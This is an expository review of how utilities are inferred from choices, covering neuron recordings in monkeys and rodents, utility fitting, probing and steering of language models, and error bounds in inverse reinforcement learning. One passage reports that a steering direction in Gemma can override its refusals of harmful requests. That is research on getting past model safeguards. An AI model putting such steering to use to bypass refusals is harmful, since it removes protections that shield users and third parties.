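Many experiments on brains involve animals choosing between drinks. In a 2006 study by Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad, monkeys chose between different amounts of two juices. Suppose a monkey picks one drop of grape juice over two drops of apple, picks four drops of apple over one of grape, and picks each equally often when the apple offer is three drops. One drop of grape is then worth three drops of apple to this monkey. The experimenters can use this ratio to put every offer on a single scale, then look for neurons whose firing varies with value on that scale.

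They recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain just above the eyes. Experiments of this kind found three groups of cells there, which *Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* describes:

- **Offer value cells** follow the value of one of the juices on offer.
- **Chosen value cells** follow the value of whichever juice the monkey picks.
- **Chosen juice cells** register which juice it picks.

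Offer value cells are weaker evidence than their name suggests. Because more of the same juice is worth more, a cell that seems to track the value of grape juice might only track its quantity. A chosen value cell can't be tracking only quantity, because it responds equally to one drop of grape juice and three drops of apple juice.

Pastor-Bernier, Stasiak and Schultz (2021), in *Reward-specific satiety affects subjective value signals in orbitofrontal cortex*, separated value from amount in another way. Their monkeys chose between bundles of two rewards. As the monkeys consumed more, they lost interest in some rewards faster than others, and the responses of orbitofrontal neurons changed along with their choices. A neuron that registered only amounts would have kept responding to the same bundle in the same way.

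The firing rate of an offer value cell rises linearly with the value of the offer, but the slope depends on the range of values available at the time. Suppose grape offers run from 0 to 4 units of value and apple offers from 0 to 10, and each group of cells can add at most 20 spikes per second. Each unit of value then adds 5 spikes per second for grape and 2 for apple. A monkey that compared raw firing rates would therefore choose grape worth 4 units, which adds 20 spikes per second, over apple worth 5 units, which adds 10.

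*Optimal coding and neuronal adaptation in economic decisions* reports that changing the range of values on offer doesn't alter monkeys' preferences, so some later stage of the decision must correct for the range's effect on these cells. An observer who wants to read utilities from the cells has to make the same correction, and so needs to know what else has been on offer.

Value signals also appear well outside the orbitofrontal cortex. *Electrophysiological population dynamics reveal context dependencies during decision making* describes recordings from electrodes in the brains of people with epilepsy, who reported how much they valued various snacks. Activity rose with the stated value at many sites in the cortex and below it. According to *Representations of Value in the Brain*, the economic model of choice had led neuroscientists to expect an abstract value signal somewhere in the nervous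 system. But people and animals also pay more attention to things they want and prepare to reach for them. Activity that rises with value could therefore be part of the valuation or one of its effects, and recordings alone show only that value can be decoded from the activity.

### Stimulating neurons and switching them off

In 2020, Sébastien Ballesta, Padoa-Schioppa and colleagues passed electric current into monkeys' orbitofrontal cortex during choices between juices, to test whether the monkeys use these signals. A weak current should raise the firing of the offer value cells for both juices. Because the cells' slopes change with the range of values, the same number of extra spikes represents more value for the juice with the wider range. In the example above, 4 extra spikes per second amount to 0.8 units of value for grape and 2 units for apple, which has the wider range. If the rest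 of the brain treats the extra spikes as value, the monkey should choose apple more often.

The monkeys' choices did shift toward the juice with the wider range, and a stronger current made their choices more erratic. *Neuronal origins of reduced accuracy and biases in economic choices* cites these experiments as showing that offer values in this region are causally linked to choices. This is a fair conclusion, because a general disturbance would explain erratic choices but not a shift toward one particular juice. One reservation is that a current affects every neuron near the electrode, whatever its function.

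The orbitofrontal cortex may compare values as well as encode them. Setogawa, Mizuhiki and colleagues (2019), in *Neurons in the monkey orbitofrontal cortex mediate reward value computation and decision-making*, showed monkeys two options in turn and found that many neurons encoded the difference in value once the second appeared. Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa (2022), in *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices*, also argue that the region helps compare options.

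Researchers can also test whether an animal needs a brain region by switching it off. Kuwabara, Kang and colleagues (2020), in *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice*, did this with light in mice that were choosing between juices. The exchange rate between the juices then changed erratically, and the mice chose less consistently. Mice had the same groups of cells as monkeys, but the cells represented value by location in mice and by type of juice in monkeys.

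Results in rats conflict. Gardner, Conroy and colleagues (2018), in *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice*, switched off the inner part of the orbitofrontal cortex, and the rats chose as before. The team had earlier found the same for the outer part. The method worked, since it disrupted the same rats' behaviour in another task that depends on the inner part. But Gore, Hernandez and colleagues (2023), in *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making*, used a different task and found that rats needed both a part of the orbitofrontal cortex and a connected area deeper in the brain, the dorsomedial striatum, to make economic choices.

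If a rat can make the same choices without a region, any value signal there was either a by-product or one of several that could guide those choices. This doesn't contradict the stimulation result, which came from monkeys, but it means that a value signal in the orbitofrontal cortex of one species isn't good evidence that another species relies on such a signal there to make choices.

### The case against values in the brain

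The neuroscientists Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv argued in 2021 that the brain may not represent economic values at all. They accept that the activity of many neurons varies with value. They dispute that the brain puts all options on a common scale, with meaningful distances between them, and normally chooses by consulting it. Their case is roughly this:

1. Experimenters infer values from choices, so any process that produces orderly choices will give them values to look for.
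2. Some such processes don't use values. People can follow simple rules, and animals can learn directly which action to take in which situation.
3. Neural activity that belongs to one of these processes, or accompanies it, can still vary with the inferred values.
4. A correlation between neural activity and inferred value is therefore poor evidence that the brain represents value.

An animal that learns actions directly may still store numbers. Suppose it has a tendency of strength 2 to take grape and one of strength 1 to take apple, and success strengthens whichever tendency it acted on. If only the difference between the strengths affects the choice, strengths of 102 and 101 would lead to the same choices. A strength then has meaning only relative to the alternatives in the same situation, so we can't use it to compare grape with water or a place to sleep.

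The stimulation experiments are good evidence that the signal affects choices. They don't show that the signal is a value on a common scale, because strengthening a tendency to pick one option would change choices too. A better test would use options that the animal had never seen together. Suppose one drop of grape juice is worth three of apple to the animal, and one drop of apple is worth two of water. An animal with a common scale should be indifferent between one drop of grape and six of water the first time it chooses between them. Tendencies learned separately for each pair wouldn't guarantee this.

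Defenders of a common scale can point to studies of people trading one kind of reward for another. The review *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice* describes a study in which part of the orbitofrontal region tracked the exchange rate between money and attractive faces. This is the right kind of evidence, because a tendency specific to money wouldn't explain it, but it is still a correlation.

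### Watching people's eyes as they choose

Where people look when choosing between gambles is also evidence of how they decide. Someone who deliberately calculated expected utilities would probably look back and forth between each payoff and its probability, while someone following a simple rule might compare the two gambles' payoffs first and ignore some of the probabilities.

Neil Stewart, Frouke Hermens and William Matthews recorded people's eye movements as they chose between gambles for "Eye Movements in Risky Choice" (2016). The pattern of looking changed very little during a choice or from one choice to another. People tended to choose the gamble they looked at more, mostly independently of the numbers in it. Stewart and colleagues concluded that these patterns fit neither prospect theory nor the priority heuristic.

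Eye movements show which numbers people take in, but not what people do with them, so they can't rule out an unconscious calculation. The link between looking longer at a gamble and choosing it is harder to reconcile with an expected-utility calculation, because the result of that calculation depends only on the numbers. But people might look longer at a gamble because they already favour it.

### Fitting utilities to language models

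In an artificial network, researchers can record every internal number, change any of them, and run the same choice again, but they still need to know which preferences to look for. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) fitted utility functions to the choices of 23 language models. They wrote descriptions of 500 outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and repeatedly asked the models which of two they preferred, requiring them to answer "A" or "B".

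The models didn't always give the same answer, so Mazeika and colleagues treated each utility as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². The probability of choosing x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²))

where Φ gives the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a number. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model chooses x about 84% of the time.

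Utility functions of this kind fit badly when preferences form cycles, such as preferring x to y, y to z and z to x. A model that chose at random between each pair of three outcomes would produce a cycle a quarter of the time, but the largest models did so less than 1% of the time. The fitted utilities also predicted choices they hadn't been fitted to, and did so better in more capable models. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

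This is good evidence that utilities can be recovered from the models' answers, but utilities can predict choices accurately even when a model has a mixture of preferences. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests the idea that a model's repeated answers combine several rankings. Suppose a model ranks three outcomes x, y, z on 60% of occasions and z, y, x on the rest. It then chooses x over y 60% of the time, and does the same for y over z and x over z. A single utility function with equal noise for each outcome would fit the first two figures but predict 69% for the third. Mazeika and colleagues counted a prediction as accurate if it matched the model's more common answer, so the single function would be right for all three pairs even though the model had two opposite rankings.

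Some models also tended to choose the same letter, "A" or "B", whichever outcome it stood for, when they had no strong preference. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as the models' way of expressing indifference when they have to choose. They found that averaging over both orders of the options made the utilities fit the choices much better. But averaging would also help if the models simply had a small bias toward one letter, because such a bias decides the answer only when two utilities are close, and swapping the order cancels it out.

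Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) found in *LLMs Contain Multitudes* that changing the task around the question had far larger effects than rewording the prompt or changing the amount of randomness in the answers. They asked five models to make choices either without any context or while writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script. Utilities for 50 outcomes kept roughly the same order across broad categories but changed a good deal within them. The median change in the models' exchange rates between outcomes was a factor of 2.47. If a model valued one life in one region as much as four in another, a change of this size would turn the four into about ten, or into 1.6.

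*Utility Engineering* estimates exchange rates between lives and reports that GPT-4o would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. Mazeika and colleagues had checked that utilities stayed stable when prompts were translated, reworded, or preceded by long passages of unrelated computer code, but none of these checks gave the model a different task.

Trhlik and colleagues conclude that such figures measure a model in a particular context, and their evidence supports this. An observer who measured utilities in one context therefore couldn't rely on them in another. The models may still have stable values, since a journalist choosing an example for an article may be thinking about the readers rather than expressing a personal preference.

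### Why a probe may not work as a lever

Mazeika and colleagues also looked for the utilities inside the models. They trained *linear probes*, which are weighted sums of a network's activations, to predict the fitted utility of the outcome the model had just read. In larger models, the probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did.

This means the utilities can be decoded, but the probe may be computing them itself. A network that has read about an asteroid strike has to represent the content of the text, and anyone who knows that content can guess that the model would prefer a fall in poverty to the strike. A probe might combine such facts into a utility even if the network never does.

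Mazeika and colleagues changed one model's preferences by retraining it on the choices of a simulated citizens' assembly. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. But retraining can change a model's answers in many ways, so this result doesn't show that the quantity the probe measures helps produce those answers.

A more direct test is *steering*, in which researchers add a chosen set of numbers to a network's activations while it runs. The probe's own weights are an obvious choice, but a direction that reads out a concept can't always be used to write it in, because the best weights for reading depend on how noisy each activation is. *BACH-V* (2026) therefore overgeneralizes when it defends this choice by saying that the same direction "can be used to write it in".

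Suppose two activations, x and y, are both higher for outcomes the model likes. On average, x is higher by 10 and y by only 0.1, but x varies widely for other reasons and y hardly varies at all. Say their variances are 100 and 0.0001. If the two vary independently, the best linear probe weights each by its difference divided by its variance:

weight on x = 10 / 100 = 0.1

weight on y = 0.1 / 0.0001 = 1,000

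The probe relies almost entirely on y. If the model's choices depend on x, pushing the activations in the probe's direction far enough to raise y by its usual 0.1 raises x by only 0.00001, and the choices don't change. Pushing in the direction of the average difference raises x by 10.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) studies a family of directions between these two extremes. One way to move between them is to add the same number to every variance before dividing. In this example, adding 100 gives weights of 0.05 and 0.001, which is already close to the average difference.

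*Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports an attempt to steer a model's ratings along directions associated with people's motives. Along the probe's direction, which relied on activations that varied little, the averages for the two reference motives were only 0.07 units apart. Pushes of up to five times that distance hardly changed the ratings, and pushes of 10 to 20 times could stop the model from answering with a digit. Steering along the difference between the averages for competitive and prosocial motives worked better, but larger pushes began to change ratings that should have stayed the same.

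A failure to steer doesn't prove that the network ignores the quantity, since the researchers may have pushed in the wrong direction. An apparent success also needs to be checked against random pushes. *Constitutional Value Potentials* (2026) steered a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on requests that set one value against another. Pushes in opposite directions moved its answers in opposite ways, but some random pushes of the same size also caused large changes.

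### Steering a model's choice of task

In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) both read a model's preferences and changed them. They had Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B choose which task to do from pairs of tasks. They fitted utilities to these choices and trained linear probes to predict the utilities of new tasks. The predictions correlated with the fitted utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen.

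To check whether the probes only read what the tasks were about, Gilg and colleagues trained similar probes on a separate network that encodes the content of text, and these did worse. In another test, the researchers told Gemma to take on an evil character. The original probe, which had scored harmless tasks above harmful ones, now scored the harmful tasks higher. The separate network was given the same instructions, but its probe still scored the harmless tasks higher. This makes it less likely that the original probe was only picking up the wording of the conversation.

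They then steered Gemma by adding the probe's direction to its activations for the text of one task and subtracting it for the other. They tested 150 pairs of tasks in both orders. Gemma chose a task about 1% of the time under the strongest steering against it, and about 99% of the time under the strongest steering towards it. Random directions of the same size had no effect. Steering also worked when one task was harmful and the other harmless, and when Gemma was playing other characters.

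Gemma causally uses this direction to choose between tasks. The direction may represent either how good each task is or something closer to a decision to do the task. Gilg and colleagues found that the same direction can override Gemma's refusals of harmful requests, which either reading would explain. The probe also distinguished true statements from false ones when Gemma wasn't choosing between tasks. This favours the reading that the direction represents good and bad in general, rather than a decision to act.

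Pushing in the probe's direction had no comparable effect on Qwen's choices, even though Qwen's probe was the more accurate of the two. Qwen's preferences can therefore be decoded, but these experiments don't show that Qwen uses the information the probe picks up. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen may respond differently to steering because its architecture sends each input through only some of its parts.

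The direction imperfectly reflected the preferences of whichever character Gemma was playing, rather than a fixed set of values. Gilg and colleagues looked for underlying preferences that stayed the same across characters and found no clear sign of any.

### Whether preferred outcomes motivate better work

A person who wants something will usually work harder to get it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether this is true of language models. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, and the utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. Then they asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical failures and translations for a competition. They told the models in each prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the work won.

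In each comparison, a model did the same task twice, once for an outcome it ranked high and once for one it ranked low. Other language models judged which piece was better without knowing about the outcomes. Zhou and Ackerman ran similar comparisons in which they changed something else in the prompt.

| Version tested | Compared with | How often the tested version won |
|---|---|---|
| Highly ranked outcome | Low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
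| Strong appeal to do well | No appeal | 76.8% |
| "You are a world-class" writer | "You are a skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

Offering the models their favourite outcomes made no reliable difference to the quality of their work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. An appeal to do well improved the work in 25 of them, so the models could have done better and the judges could detect the improvement. Offering harmful outcomes made the work worse, so the prize did affect how the models performed.

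Zhou and Ackerman also found that offering highly ranked outcomes produced no better work than offering no outcome. This comparison matters because many of the low-ranked outcomes may still have been worth working for. In three of the four sets, every outcome saved lives, and the outcomes differed only in whose lives or which animals.

The result shows that a utility function can predict almost every choice a model makes in one setting but fail to predict its effort in another. Predicting choices well is therefore weak evidence that the function describes a goal the model pursues in general. The models may still have values. They might work equally well for any sponsor, as a conscientious translator might for any client, or they might not believe the sponsor is real.

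### Plans inside a network that plays Sokoban

Researchers have better evidence that some networks plan than that they represent utilities. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid. One wrong push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The network learned by trial and error over 250 million moves. Its designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a search procedure, but it solved more puzzles when it had extra time to compute before moving, as a planner would.

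Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict what the network would do at each square later in the game. One set predicted whether the player would step onto the square, and from which direction. The other predicted whether the player would push a box off it, and in which direction. Probes trained on the network's activations did far better than probes trained on the board, so the network had already computed much of what it would do.

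Together, the predictions for all the squares look like a set of routes. In the examples Bush and colleagues examined, routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, several at a time, and the network sometimes replaced a blocked route with a longer one. When the researchers made the player wait five turns before moving, the decoded routes became steadily better predictions of what it later did.

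They then tried to change the plans. They designed puzzles with a short route and a long one, either for the player or for a box, where the network would normally take the short one. To make it take the long route, they added the probe's weights for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the weights for the correct direction to the activations at the start of the long one. They did this in 200 puzzles of each kind, in each of the network's three layers. An attempt succeeded if the player solved the puzzle by the long route.

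| Route changed | Layer | Success with probe weights | Success with random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player's | 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| Player's | 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% |
| Player's | 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's | 1 | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| Box's | 2 | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| Box's | 3 | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random weights had the same overall size as the probe's, and their success varied widely between sets. Some random disturbances at the right squares were evidently enough to divert the player. The result was clearest for boxes in the third layer, where random weights hardly ever worked and the probe's weights worked four times out of five. Overall, this is strong evidence that the network causally uses its plans.

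When experimenters changed how a neural network solved a Sokoban puzzle, it still put every box on a target. This isn't evidence of a utility function, because the experimenters changed the network's method without changing its goal. The network may score routes and choose the best, but it could also reject a route that runs into a wall, without comparing scores. To find a utility, researchers would have to identify a number in the network that represents how good some result is, raise it, and see the network give up something else to get that result. Sokoban offers few opportunities for this test, because solving a puzzle requires all four boxes to reach targets.

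### Comparing the evidence from brains and networks

Researchers have found more value signals in brains and networks than they have shown to affect choices. Many brain regions carry such signals, and Gilg and colleagues found that several independent directions in a network tracked its preferences. Some of these signals could be by-products. A language model might represent how pleasant a passage is because this helps it predict the next word, just as part of a monkey's brain might become active because the monkey is about to reach for something it wants.

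Steering a network is more precise than stimulating a brain, because researchers can change one direction and repeat the same choice with and without the change. But the monkey experiment was a better test of whether the signal is a value, because researchers predicted which juice the monkey would favour from the amount of value the extra spikes should represent. Moving Gemma's choices from 1% to 99% shows that the direction strongly affects its choices, but not that it measures value on a consistent scale. A comparable test would raise one task's value by one unit of fitted utility and check that the task overtakes only those that had been less than one unit ahead.

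Passing that test wouldn't establish that an agent has a single utility function, because the same values would also have to guide its choices in other situations. Experiments with two juices can't test for that consistency. Language models have so far done poorly on it, since their exchange rates change with the writing task and their preferences change with the character they play. Evidence of planning doesn't establish a single utility function either, because a network could use the same planning process to pursue conflicting goals in different situations.

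## How a wrong model of choice distorts the inferred utility

Most observers can't record or change an agent's internal states, so they infer its utilities from its choices. This requires an assumption about how the agent chooses. The assumption is misspecified if it differs from the decision process that produced the behaviour. Some misspecifications are harmless, but others lead the observer to conclude that an agent prefers the option it values least.

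### Noisy choices

Suppose someone chooses A over B 73% of the time. A common model of such choices, the binary logit, makes the probability depend on the gap between the two utilities:

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β × (U(A) − U(B))))

The noise parameter β is higher when choices are less noisy. Rearranging the formula gives the gap:

U(A) − U(B) = ln(0.73 / 0.27) / β

This is about 1.0 if β is 1 and 0.5 if β is 2. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that developers use the same formula when they train language models on people's comparisons between answers.

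The choices reveal only β multiplied by the gap, so an observer can't tell someone who cares a lot but chooses carelessly from someone who cares little but chooses carefully. If β is the same for every choice, an observer who assumes the wrong β multiplies every gap by the same number, which doesn't change which option is best under the inferred utilities. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) likewise treats an expert with an unexpected level of randomness as one with a rescaled reward.

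It does matter if β varies. Suppose a person compares A with B when tired, with a β of 1, and B with C when rested, with a β of 2, and chooses A over B and B over C 73% of the time. If C has a utility of 0, B has 0.5 and A has 1.5. An observer who assumes a β of 1 throughout infers 0, 1 and 2 instead. If the person is then offered either B for certain or a gamble with a 40% chance of A and a 60% chance of C, the gamble is better, with an expected utility of 0.6 against 0.5 for B. The observer calculates 0.8 for the gamble and 1 for B, and so would wrongly choose B on the person's behalf.

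Someone who never makes a mistake reveals even less, because choosing A every time fits any large enough gap in utility. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* excludes perfectly consistent experts for this reason. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) finds a similar limit for agents whose average shortfall from the best policy shrinks as they learn. In general, an observer can work out only which action such an agent prefers in each state. Assuming logit choice allows guarantees about the whole reward function, but the paper notes that a perfect logit chooser must already know exactly how good each action is, which a learner doesn't.

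### Impatience that looks like a preference

Suppose a forager can reach a berry in one step or a larger fruit in five. The berry has a utility of 4 and the fruit a utility of 10, but the forager multiplies utility by 0.7 for each step of delay. At the moment of choice, the berry is worth 4 × 0.7 = 2.8 to the forager and the fruit is worth 10 × 0.7⁵ ≈ 1.7. With a β of 1, the forager chooses the berry about 75% of the time.

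An observer who assumes that the forager doesn't discount will infer that the berry's utility is 1.1 higher than the fruit's, when it is actually 6 lower. If the observer can put either item directly in front of the forager, the observer will offer the berry, and the forager will get a utility of 4 instead of 10. Watching more choices of the same kind would make the observer more confident in the wrong estimate. Putting both items one step away would expose the error, because the forager would then take the fruit more than 98% of the time.

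Machine learning researchers call the inference of rewards from behaviour *inverse reinforcement learning*. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans explain how a misspecified model can cause errors in this inference. In one example, Alice has nine days to do a tedious task, such as writing a paper, and does it on the last day. A fully rational agent would do the task on the first day or never.

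Alice could be a *hyperbolic discounter*, whose preferences between two dates change as the dates approach. Suppose she divides the value of anything by one plus the number of days until it happens. Working costs her 1 on the day, and finishing brings a reward of 2.5 the day after. Her options then look like this:

- Working today is worth −1 + 2.5/2 = 0.25.
- Working tomorrow is worth −1/2 + 2.5/3 = 0.33.

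She puts the work off and faces the same comparison the next day. On the last day, the alternative to working is never finishing, which is worth 0, so she works.

Steinhardt and Evans simulated two observers of such an agent. One assumed that Alice chose optimally apart from random noise. After six days, this observer was very confident that she cared less about finishing the task than about avoiding the work. When she finished the task on the last day, the observer's estimate returned to about where it had started, because the observer could explain the whole sequence only as noise. The other observer allowed for hyperbolic discounting and never became confident that she didn't care.

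### Wrong assumptions about knowledge and plans

An observer can also be wrong about what an agent knows. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who walks to a café that has already closed. An observer who assumes the person knew this might infer that they wanted a walk. Someone who keeps forgetting passwords may seem to enjoy resetting them. An observer who wrongly thinks an agent can do something will mistake the agent's failure to do it for a choice.

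*Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics* (2026) studies a related problem, in which mistaken beliefs about the state of the world distort the descriptions of behaviour used to infer rewards. In its simulations, larger distortions generally made the reward harder to recover, and collecting more comparisons helped.

When a person is following a long-term plan, an observer can predict nearly everything they do and still be wrong about what they want. Steinhardt and Evans describe someone who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve an important goal on day 100. An observer who thinks the person enjoys boring tasks will predict 99% of the days correctly. An observer who understands the plan could get all of them right, but a few small errors about its details would bring that score below 99%, and accuracy alone would then favor the first observer.

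The details of how the person works might reveal the goal, since people study differently for an exam than for fun. Steinhardt and Evans think this is reasonable but point to a similar expectation that failed. Linguists describe sentences as trees of nested phrases, yet language models built on such trees had predicted the next word less well than models that treated text as a simple chain. A better account of the mechanism doesn't always lead to better predictions, especially when its details are slightly wrong.

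### Which misspecifications are tolerable

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, work out exactly how each standard model of choice can be wrong and still lead to an accurate enough reward function. They assume the observer has unlimited data, so no errors come from having too little of it. The inferred reward function is accurate enough if it gives the same best policies as the true one or, by a stricter standard, ranks all policies in the same order.

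| The observer assumes that the agent | Tolerable errors if only the best policies matter | Tolerable errors if the whole order matters |
|---|---|---|
| Makes logit choices | Any, provided the agent sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong noise parameter |
| Maximises reward plus a bonus for unpredictability | No simple rule | A wrong weight on the bonus |
| Always acts optimally | None | None |

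Under the logit model, an observer can still identify the best policies if the noise varies from one situation to another. But this guarantee covers only the environment in which the observer watched the agent, so it doesn't help the observer who misjudged the gamble.

The guarantees in the table also depend on the observer using the right discount rate and knowing how actions affect the world. The impatient forager usually goes for the berry, which isn't the best action for an agent that doesn't discount, so the logit model isn't robust to the observer's error. Skalse and Abate prove that none of the standard models is robust to a wrong discount rate or wrong transition probabilities, except in special cases such as an environment where actions make no difference. In 2022, they still presumed that a slight error in either would make the inferred reward function only slightly wrong.

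### How large the error in the reward can get

In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove that even a tiny error in the assumed discount rate can badly distort the inferred reward function. They measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that two functions rank all policies identically and 1 means that they rank them in opposite orders. Most pairs of reward functions are about 0.5 apart. The standard models can't guarantee a distance below 0.5 between the inferred and true reward functions, however small the error in the discount rate, so the inferred function could be no closer to the truth than one chosen at random.

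For example, suppose an agent can reach an exit directly, for a reward of 1, or by a two-step detour that pays nothing. The agent multiplies rewards by 0.90 for each step of delay, but the observer thinks the figure is 0.91. The agent prefers the direct route, and the observer could infer the correct rewards. But the observer could also infer that the detour pays 182 on its first step and costs 200 on its second. At the assumed rate, its value is

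182 − 0.91 × 200 = 0

so this fits the agent's behaviour equally well. At the agent's real rate, the value is

182 − 0.90 × 200 = 2

which is more than the direct route's 1. Anyone who later learned the right discount rate and combined it with these rewards would send the agent on the detour.

An observer's wrong beliefs about the effects of actions can also distort the inferred utility. In another example, adapted from Skalse and Abate, a forager is on slippery ground. When it steps right, it goes straight right, diagonally up or diagonally down with equal probability. It gets −1 for going straight right and 2 for each diagonal slide, an average of 1, and the signs are reversed for steps to the left. The forager will therefore usually step right. An observer who doesn't know about the slipping will infer that it likes going straight right, when on dry ground that is the move it would most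 like to avoid.

Small errors in recording behaviour can be just as damaging. With a β of 1, an agent that values A 0.005 more than B chooses A 50.1% of the time, and an observer who measures 49.9% will infer the opposite preference. The observer can't dismiss this error as trivial, because an agent that cares a great deal but chooses very noisily would produce the same percentages as one that hardly cares. Assuming a minimum size for the reward function as a whole doesn't solve the problem, because large rewards that cancel out, like the 182 and 200 on the detour, can meet that minimum without affecting any choice.

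These are worst-case results, so a single bad pair of reward functions can prevent a guarantee. An observer might reasonably reject the pair of 182 and −200 as far-fetched. Skalse and Abate accept that ruling out some reward functions in advance could help, as long as the observer doesn't rule out the true one.

### When a better model of choice gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, are more optimistic, though they too begin with a bad case. They consider a person who chooses a number between 0 and 1. An unknown reward parameter, θ, determines whether the person prefers low or high numbers. The observer assumes a logit model, sees the person choose 1, and infers that θ is close to 1.

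In fact θ is close to 0, and when θ is that low, a bias makes the person a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose a number within a tiny interval next to 1. If the interval is a trillionth wide, they still choose from it less than once in a thousand times. The observer's model therefore describes the person's behaviour almost exactly, even though the inferred value of θ is almost as wrong as it could be.

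Hong and colleagues prove that something similar can happen with any assumed model and any data set when actions are continuous. They think it is unlikely in practice because the bias has to fall on exactly the actions the observer saw. The example also relies on a choice the person would rarely make.

They then give a condition that rules out such cases, called *strong log-concavity*. The logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the unknown reward parameter, must curve downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. The average squared error in the inferred parameter is then limited:

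average squared error ≤ (2/c) × D

Here D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the person's real choice probabilities and the model's, measured in nats and averaged over the situations the person encounters.

The limit is useful only if c isn't too small. Suppose β is 1, D is 0.01, and the unknown parameter is the gap between two utilities. If the observer knows that the gap is at most 1 in either direction, c is about 0.20 and the typical error is at most about 0.3. If the gap could be as large as 4.6, which would mean choosing the better option 99% of the time, c falls to 0.01 and the limit on the error rises to about 1.4, again because the choices of a very reliable chooser reveal little about how strongly they prefer one option.

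The condition can also fail in ordinary settings. Hong and colleagues describe a three-by-three grid in which going up is the best move if the goal is worth between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is worth 5. The probability of going up therefore falls and then rises again as the reward increases.

Hong and colleagues also show that D is at most proportional to the error in the discount rate, which seems to contradict Skalse and Abate. The results differ because Hong and colleagues assume that a single value of the reward parameter fits the behaviour best. In their gridworlds, for example, the only unknown is how much the goal is worth, so an observer can't explain behaviour with large rewards that cancel out. Skalse and Abate object that real problems usually have many reward functions that fit equally well, and that Hong and colleagues don't establish when log-concavity should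 hold.

The limit on D can also be too loose to help. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount rates of 0.90 and 0.91, the limit is 11. Guessing that all five actions are equally likely would give a D of no more than 1.6.

The experiments are more encouraging than this formula. In three small gridworlds, a simulated person could go for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer point worth 1. The person either discounted the future too steeply or underestimated the risk of moving in an unintended direction, and the observer assumed neither bias. As the biases grew, the error in the goal's inferred value grew at most in proportion to D. The pattern was similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. There, the observer had to infer the pad's location.

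Hong and colleagues also collected Lunar Lander games from ten people and trained a program to imitate them. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers then tested models of choice that mixed near-optimal play with the imitation program. The more a model resembled the imitation program, the smaller the error in the inferred location of the landing pad.

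This is good evidence that improving a model can improve the inferred reward when only one number is unknown. But the researchers improved the model by mixing in the policy they were trying to explain, so each improvement moved it directly towards the right answer. Someone who corrects one real bias while overlooking another has no guarantee of moving towards the right answer.

Another approach avoids writing down a model of choice. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting people's behaviour on tasks where their rewards are already known, then training a program to predict rewards from behaviour. This could capture biases that nobody has named, but somebody must know the rewards for the training tasks, and people must make similar mistakes on the new ones.

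### Small errors over many steps

Errors in predicting single choices add up when an observer wants to predict a long sequence of actions. If a model has a 1% chance of being wrong at each step, independently of the others, the chance of at least one deviation in 100 steps is

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.63

How much this matters depends on what happens after a deviation. Suppose a machine uses the model to imitate an expert and earns 1 point for each step it gets right. If each mistake affects only the step where it happens, the machine loses an average of 1 point out of 100. If the first mistake also makes every later step wrong, it loses an average of 37.

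Ross and Bagnell proved a limit on this loss in 2010 for *behaviour cloning*, in which a machine learns to copy an expert's action in each state without inferring a reward. As *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) restates it, the limit is roughly

loss ≤ the smaller of H and εH²

where H is the number of steps and ε is the probability of copying the wrong action. The result assumes that the expert never chooses at random, that each step is worth at most 1, and that ε describes performance in the states the expert visits. It doesn't assume anything about how the machine behaves in states the expert never reaches.

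With 100 steps and a 1% error rate, εH² is 100, so the machine could lose everything. This is worse than 37 because the errors needn't be evenly spread. A machine that always gets the first step wrong but would copy the expert perfectly on the other 99 also averages a 1% error rate, and if the first mistake is irreversible, it loses all 100 steps. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than about 1 would require an error rate of 0.01%.

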